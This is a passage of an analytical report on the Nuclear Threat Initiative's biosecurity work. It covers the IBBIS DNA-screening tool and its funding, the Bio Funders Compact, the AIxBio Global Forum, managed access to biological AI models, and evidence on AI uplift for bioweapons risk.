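IBBIS reports adoption in percentages precise enough to work out some of the underlying numbers. In an autumn 2026 update, IBBIS wrote that the number of organizations at any stage from considering commec to using it had grown by 21.43 percent in a quarter. China's share rose from 10.71 to 17.65 percent, and Chinese organizations made up half of the newcomers. These figures fit an increase from 28 organizations to 34, with the number in China rising from three to six.

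The number of actual users grew by 25 percent from what IBBIS acknowledged was a low base, so the increase could have been as small as from four users to five. Users include Dynegene, a large Chinese DNA seller, and a new user in Latin America that now screens every order automatically. The 34 organizations are in 16 countries, so the tool has reached well beyond the United States and Europe, but most of them aren't using it yet. Adoption takes a median of seven months from first contact, and IBBIS has found that in-person visits help.

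These are small numbers for a tool that came out in 2024. Sentinel Bio, a philanthropic fund that supports IBBIS, wants more than 80 percent of companies selling synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Companies can also meet this target with other tools, including the free SecureDNA, so commec's user count is a poor measure of screening worldwide, though a better one of how far NTI's own software has spread.

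IBBIS may have more influence through standards, which could benefit even companies that don't install commec. It hosts the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, which has classified more than 1.1 million sequences so that different screening tools can flag the same ones. According to IBBIS, the consortium has over 30 member organizations, including all the major makers of screening tools, and regulators are building its standards into their own.

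### Who paid for IBBIS

The 2023 grant to NTI, which mentions gene synthesis, is the clearest link between Open Philanthropy's money and IBBIS. Open Philanthropy's earlier program support probably helped too, since it was in place while NTI designed IBBIS and wrote the software.

As far as its public statements show, IBBIS's money as a separate organization came from elsewhere, and it credits Founders Pledge with its core funding. Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* lists the launch of IBBIS among the projects its donors supported. In *International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science*, Founders Pledge attributes its interest to the need for practical tools against risks from biotechnology, including catastrophic ones.

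Sentinel Bio became the main source of new money. In July 2025 it gave IBBIS $36,000 and promised to match up to $175,000 in industry contributions to the standards consortium. It made another grant in May 2026, but IBBIS had not published the amount by that autumn. These grants mainly paid for standards and policy work, with only small overhead contributions toward the software.

None of IBBIS's three 2026 appeals mentions a direct grant from Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving, but they don't rule one out, because they are requests for particular projects rather than full accounts of IBBIS's funding. According to the appeals, after commec left NTI, it was supported by an unrestricted grant that IBBIS received at its founding in 2023. IBBIS had never received money specifically for the software.

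By 2026 the funding under that arrangement was running out. IBBIS asked for between $206,000 and $420,500 to develop commec for another year, and warned that without new money the project would go into maintenance mode in November. Its appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund showed no bids. The standards consortium had enough money to last until the end of 2026 and asked for between $162,500 and $539,800 for 2027. The two minimum requests add up to $368,500, less than 5 percent of Open Philanthropy's 2023 grant to NTI.

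A third appeal did better. The funder grantmaking.ai paid for a staff member to work for six months on persuading companies to adopt screening, and Manifund donors added some money. But Tessa Alexanian, who had led commec since 2024, moved to Sentinel Bio in November 2026 to run its DNA security program. IBBIS had arranged for someone on the existing team to succeed her, though the minimum budget would pay for only one full-time developer.

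NTI spent five years building IBBIS, so it is odd that the project is short of a few hundred thousand dollars just as governments begin to require what it does. At the launch, NTI said the initial funding would let IBBIS expand beyond DNA screening within three years. Those three years are nearly up, and all three appeals are still about screening.

### The Bio Funders Compact

NTI had suggested that IBBIS might later work with research funders on reviewing risky science. Instead, NTI started that work itself with the Bio Funders Compact, four months after the Munich launch. Like IBBIS, the compact emerged from BIRRI, but it tries to reduce risk before an experiment begins, when a funder is deciding whether to pay for it. In NTI's *Bio Funders Compact* (2024), signatories acknowledge that this decision gives them leverage.

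CEPI's *International Bio Funders Compact to Integrate Biosecurity into Life Science Research Funding* (2024) sets out the five pledges. A signatory promises to review biosecurity and biosafety before awarding money and to assess afterward whether the researchers follow good practice. It also agrees to write an implementation plan, put a person or team in charge, and share good practice with other funders. The pledges don't specify a level of risk at which a funder must refuse a proposal.

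The founding funders were the Global Health Security Fund, Sentinel Bio and CEPI, which finances vaccine development. NTI's *International Bio Funders Compact* still listed only those three in August 2026, more than two years later. CEPI's membership is significant because it has supported more than 50 vaccine candidates or vaccine technologies. Sentinel Bio, by contrast, exists to reduce biological risks and was unlikely to fund reckless research anyway. Open Philanthropy, which funds biomedical research as well as biosecurity, isn't on the list.

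NTI has since added a Bio Funders Forum and, in December 2025, practical guidance for funders. The review process in NTI (2026) has three steps and applies only to proposals already shortlisted for scientific merit. The first step quickly clears low-risk projects so that reviewers can spend their time on the few that need it, which addresses a reasonable concern about the burden of review. Funders can use the guidance without signing the Compact, so the number of signatories may understate the Compact's influence, but no one has published a count of funders that have changed their reviews because of it.

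Binding rules have begun to appear here too. A July 2026 US policy is meant to hold researchers, institutions and funders accountable for evaluating and reporting high-risk research, according to the director of the National Institutes of Health, quoted in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

### Can voluntary measures work?

One objection to both products is that the people most worth stopping can avoid them. A customer turned away by one company can try another, and a researcher can apply to a funder that asks fewer questions. NTI makes a similar argument for binding US law. Companies that serve only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and careful companies have to compete with those that skip it.

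IBBIS replies that voluntary screening still deters misuse, because if many companies screen even where the law doesn't require it, someone with bad intentions can't safely assume that any particular seller won't. It also argues that voluntary adoption makes compulsory screening easier to introduce, because governments can more easily require screening when companies already have a free tool for it.

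The second argument is stronger, and recent events give it some support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes a June 2026 open letter in which leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the heads of major AI companies called for mandatory screening. Companies that already screen have a commercial reason to want this, since a law would impose the same costs on their competitors. NTI has close ties to the industry, and the chief executive of Twist Bioscience, a large DNA maker, sits on its board. Hopkins is right to list regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves, among the risks, although these interests don't make the case for a law wrong.

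IBBIS is also counting on regulation to bring in the companies that have held out so far. Its campaign targets sellers in China, India, South Korea and Brazil that want to keep their US and European customers. The technical lead who wrote the appeal estimated a roughly 15 percent chance that none of the expected rules in California, the United States and the EU would be strict enough to motivate them. The sellers might also care less about those markets than IBBIS assumes. Monrad and colleagues, whose fund has backed much of this work, acknowledge that screening could become less robust than they had hoped, in which case they would shift their priorities.

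The deterrence argument doesn't apply well to the Compact. A DNA seller can keep its exact practices private, but the Compact's list of signatories is public, so a researcher who wants to avoid a review can apply to other funders. The Compact is more likely to help with well-meaning scientists who haven't thought through the dangers of a project. To do that, it needs signatures from the large public and private funders that pay for most life-science research, and none of the big government research agencies has signed.

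## The AIxBio Global Forum: what it does about AI-enabled biological risks

NTI's work on artificial intelligence, like its work on DNA orders, grew out of the concern that someone could obtain the means to cause a catastrophic outbreak. Carter, Wheeler and colleagues (2023) interviewed more than 30 experts for an NTI report, *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences*, which distinguishes two kinds of AI system. General chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude learn mostly from human writing and answer questions on almost any subject. Biological AI models learn from data such as protein and DNA sequences, and specialists use them to predict how molecules behave or to design new ones.

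A chatbot could guide someone with little training through information that is already public, so more people could attempt an attack. A biological model might help a skilled attacker do more harm by designing a toxin or pathogen worse than anything in nature. Carter and colleagues pointed out that an attacker would still need money, equipment, materials and practical laboratory skill. They also reported that experts disagreed about how serious the risks were and which tools posed the greatest.

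The Frontier Model Forum's industry brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) cites early evidence that general-purpose AI agents can choose and operate some biological tools. If the agents get good at this, people without specialist training could use them to run specialist software.

### From a recommendation to a forum

Carter and colleagues recommended an international "AI-Bio Forum" where AI developers and biosecurity experts would work out safeguards together. NTI held a scoping meeting on January 11, 2024. The forum held its first meeting online on April 10–11, with more than 25 participants, according to NTI. They included staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and experts from China, India, Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States.

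Two working groups first met that autumn. The group on safeguards for biological design tools met on September 25, and the group on forecasting and testing for risks met on October 17. Teran, a consultant to NTI, said more than 50 experts took part across the two sessions.

The date of the formal launch is less clear. NTI lists the launch among its 2025 achievements, although the group had been meeting since the previous April. NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* puts the membership at more than 25, including people from Google DeepMind, IBBIS, RAND and Tianjin University.

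### The Munich exercise

On February 13, 2025, NTI held a tabletop exercise at the Munich Security Conference, where participants talked through an invented crisis. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey et al., 2025) describes the scenario, in which an extremist group that includes trained microbiologists poses as a biotechnology startup, engineers a virus with the help of AI tools and releases it. Thirteen months into the scenario, there have been more than 850 million cases and 60 million deaths.

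Those totals come from an epidemic model, and NTI's team chose some of the most important inputs, including life-threatening paralysis in a tenth of infections and no vaccine for 400 days. The totals show how bad an engineered pandemic could be, but they aren't evidence of how likely AI is to cause one. The 14 participants agreed that the scenario was plausible, but the group's judgment wasn't independent because three of them were NTI's president, a member of its board and the former head of its biosecurity program.

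The exercise is more informative about which safeguards the participants preferred:

| Measure | Participants' view |
|---|---|
| Managed access, which lets only vetted users reach riskier tools | Most promising; moderately to highly effective, and feasible |
| Incentives, such as conditions on research grants | Supported, especially within countries |
| Screening built into the tools | Valuable, but the technology is immature |
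| Codes of conduct | Easy to adopt, but may not stop a determined attacker |
| Penalties and sanctions | Sharply divided |
| Limits on training data | Least support; most would reject them or explore them only in narrow cases |

In its report on 2025, NTI credits the participants with the recommendations that followed, but Severance and colleagues state that they developed the recommendations themselves and that the participants don't necessarily share them. They recommend that governments, industry and philanthropists fund research on safeguards, and that more countries set up AI safety institutes with biosecurity in their remit. They also recommend wider use of AI against outbreaks and a global platform to spread good practice, and give NTI's own forum as an example of such a platform.

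### The June 2025 statement

Four months after Munich, more than 35 experts signed NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI*, and the list has since grown to 43. Signatories include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark, the geneticist George Church, an Anthropic employee and several scientists in China. They warn that a skilled attacker could use AI to create something more dangerous than any natural pathogen, and that without adequate safeguards this could become feasible "within the next few years."

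The signatories call on governments, industry, academia, philanthropy and civil society to develop rules and technical safeguards together, without giving any of them a separate task. NTI makes its own, more specific requests in *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks*. NTI wants governments and private funders to pay for research on safeguards, and governments to promote the results through guidelines, regulation and financial incentives. It asks life-science funders to reward responsible development, including through the Bio Funders Compact. It makes no separate request of AI companies or working scientists.

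General wording is easier to agree to, which may be how NTI got both Chinese academics and an Anthropic employee to sign the statement. NTI promoted it that August in Geneva, at a meeting on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention.

### Comparing tests of AI models

In 2026, NTI added a working group on tests of what AI systems can do in biology. It runs the group with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization, and gets technical advice from SecureBio, a US nonprofit that designs such tests. NTI says that AI companies use the results when they decide whether to restrict a model, but that evaluators in China, Europe and the United States use different methods. Even setting a model's reasoning effort to "high" instead of "max" may change its score, and evaluators don't always report the setting.

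NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) separates three kinds of study. Capability evaluations measure how well a model does on set tasks. Safeguard evaluations check whether a model's protections stop it from giving harmful help. Uplift studies compare people who have AI with people who don't. According to NTI, none of them directly measures biological risk, which also depends on who the attacker is and whether the AI removes an obstacle that was stopping them.

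The group won't test or certify models. It keeps its membership private and discusses only public information. These rules probably make it easier for Chinese and American evaluators to meet, but they also prevent the group from comparing companies' unpublished results. In August 2026, the group was still planning its main products: a research agenda, a common vocabulary, a template for reporting results, and an exercise in which members would interpret the same finding.

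In 2026, the forum has mostly published reviews of technical progress. NTI released one in March and another for the spring. Its summary of the spring review describes "steady, incremental progress" in biological tools, while its headline for an accompanying article refers to "accelerating capabilities".

### Managed access and limits on training data

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) is NTI's fullest account of managed access, the safeguard that the Munich participants liked best. Managed access depends on what a developer releases, because anyone who has a model's code and weights (the numbers it has learned) can run the model, retrain it, remove its protections and pass it on. The developer can't take the code and weights back after publishing them.

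Carter and Butchello therefore sort tools into four levels of risk and would let developers publish only the lowest level in full. To use the rest, people would have to show a legitimate purpose, and the checks would be stricter at higher levels. A developer could also keep a model on its own computers and let users send it requests. Because the developer could then monitor use and keep the protections in place, it could admit more people with lighter checks. Google DeepMind already does something similar with AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures. Anyone can use a version online, but only people with an academic or other noncommercial affiliation can download the weights.

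This would be a big change for a field in which universities build most of the models and often share them freely. Carter and Butchello ask funders to help pay for hosting. Early in 2026, NTI still had to define the risk tiers clearly and find partners for a demonstration platform. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes a scheme that could start sooner. Research institutions would vouch for their own scientists, and software would check for dangerous outputs and suspicious behavior. The scheme would need no new law, but independent researchers might struggle to find anyone to vouch for them.

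Another option is to leave data on dangerous viruses out of a model's training. The developers of two prominent models, Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3, have done this. But if the weights are public, someone can later train the model on the missing data. Most of the Munich participants also doubted that limits on data could work, because so much of the data is already public. NTI has proposed a narrower measure, a framework for access to newly generated data. The participants hardly discussed future or privately held data, so their doubts are only weak evidence against that proposal.

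### Where the 3 percent figure comes from

The Nuclear Threat Initiative states on its website that fewer than 3 percent of biological AI models have safeguards. This matches the count in *Announcing Expanded Biology AI Coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025), from the research group Epoch AI, which looked at more than 360 models. It counted data filtering, risk evaluations, refusal of harmful requests and access controls as safeguards, and found that the most capable models tended to have more safeguards.

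Epoch AI's *Expanding Our Analysis of Biological AI Models* is a newer and larger count. Epoch AI searched for papers on models released since September 2024 and used language models to help narrow about 34,000 results to 1,196 AI models. Of these, 3.2 percent had documented safeguards. The share was 95 percent for leading general-purpose language models and 1.4 percent for the rest. By those percentages, about 38 models had safeguards, and only about 17 of them were biological models. Testing before release was also rare, with a risk assessment or an evaluation reported for 3 percent of all models.

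The true share may be a little higher, because language models did most of the initial reading and could have missed some safeguards. Epoch AI checked every reported safeguard by hand but didn't assess whether the safeguards worked.

The larger problem is that NTI's 3 percent figure doesn't show what share of high-risk models lack safeguards, which would be more useful to know. About half of the models design proteins or small molecules, and Carter and Butchello write that many biological tools add little to biosecurity risk. Under their own framework, the least risky tools should have few or no restrictions.

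### The talks with China

Open Philanthropy expected its October 2017 grant to support biosecurity work in China. NTI's partner there is the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA), and their talks are "Track II", meaning that experts take part without representing their governments. According to NTI, more than 20 experts met online on April 2, 2024, and a second online round on January 14–15, 2025, covered AI and DNA screening. The two sides met in Beijing in November 2025, which NTI calls the first in-person dialogue since 2018.

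The Beijing meeting led to the *CACDA-NTI Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity*, dated February 2026. The two organizations call for mandatory DNA screening, joint assessment of new risks and technical safeguards for AI in biology. They also agree that no one should ever create mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules.

Agreement on mandatory screening is useful because both countries have large DNA industries, but the statement doesn't bind either government. It addresses misuse by non-state groups, while the November 2018 grant was partly for dialogues on threats from states, which are much harder to raise with a Chinese arms control body. The 2017 grant had run out more than five years before the statement appeared, so it could have paid only for the early contacts.

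### Who pays for the forum

NTI doesn't name a funder on the forum's page. Open Philanthropy is linked to the forum through program support, not a grant that names the forum. The clearest sign is in the Munich report, where NTI writes that the exercise and report "would not have been possible" without Open Philanthropy.

Other donors funded specific parts of the work. Fidelity Charitable, which distributes money on behalf of individual donors, supported the 2023 report. Sentinel Bio, a backer of IBBIS, funded the managed access framework and both of Epoch AI's counts. A Sentinel Bio staff member belongs to the forum.

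In 2026, OpenAI also began funding NTI's work in this area. Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used to make bioweapons* reports that OpenAI picked NTI and 13 other organizations from more than 400 applicants. NTI is studying how developers and biosecurity experts can share information about AI risks between countries and laboratories that are subject to different laws. The 14 grantees share $1 million, and each can also receive up to $1 million in credits for using OpenAI's models. OpenAI has not disclosed NTI's share.

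OpenAI makes the kind of models whose risks the forum studies, so its grant raises a question about NTI's independence. An equal share of the cash would be about $71,000, or 1.5 percent of what NTI | bio spent in 2025, which seems too little to buy much influence. The credits could be worth far more, though NTI can spend them only on OpenAI's products. NTI's need for AI companies' cooperation is a bigger concern, because it could make NTI reluctant to criticize them even if they gave it no money. Publishing the grant's size and terms would help outsiders judge its influence.

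### Does AI help people do dangerous biology?

In 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on a written SecureBio test about troubleshooting laboratory work. Results were less clear when Active Site and the AI evaluator METR ran a randomized trial in an actual laboratory that summer. In the trial, 153 beginners attempted tasks resembling the steps needed to produce a virus. Of those with AI models, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet. The AI group did better on four of five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

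The trial is good evidence against a large effect on beginners at that time. It can't rule out a moderate effect, because only about nine people across both groups finished the core tasks. AI models have also improved a lot since mid-2025.

The National Academies report *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) found that existing biological AI models could design simple molecules such as toxins but not a new virus. Later that year, researchers used AI to design a working virus not found in nature. The virus infects bacteria, not people, but it shows how quickly such findings can go out of date.

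Skeptics argue that lack of information was never the main obstacle, since an attacker still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. They also regard much of the research as young and speculative. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* partly supports them, concluding that existing evaluations aren't strong evidence that chatbots can enable amateurs to make bioweapons. But it attributes this mainly to the limits of the tests, and still concludes that Anthropic was largely justified in adopting stricter precautions.

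NTI can also reply that beginners aren't its only concern. Hayley Severance, who helps lead NTI | bio, told Scientific American that NTI worries about already sophisticated people becoming able to do even more. A trial with beginners can't test that, and there is less evidence about it. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* notes that most measurement so far has been of general-purpose AI, and that basic facts about what biological models can do are missing. NTI's managed access framework is meant to control biological models.

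Critics also say that one funder, Open Philanthropy, paid for much of the work raising the alarm, and this criticism has some merit. Besides NTI and its Munich exercise, Open Philanthropy has funded the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, whose director signed the 2025 statement. Sentinel Bio funded several of the other studies. When a few donors with similar views fund a small field, researchers who doubt the danger may find it harder to get grants, and agreement among the grantees is weaker evidence than it seems.

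But this doesn't explain all of the concern. The US government requested the National Academies study, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all released models with extra biological safeguards because they couldn't rule out the danger. AI companies may gain from making their products sound powerful, but those safeguards cost them money and annoy legitimate users. Epoch AI also published its doubts about the evaluations, even though Sentinel Bio funded its counts of biological models.
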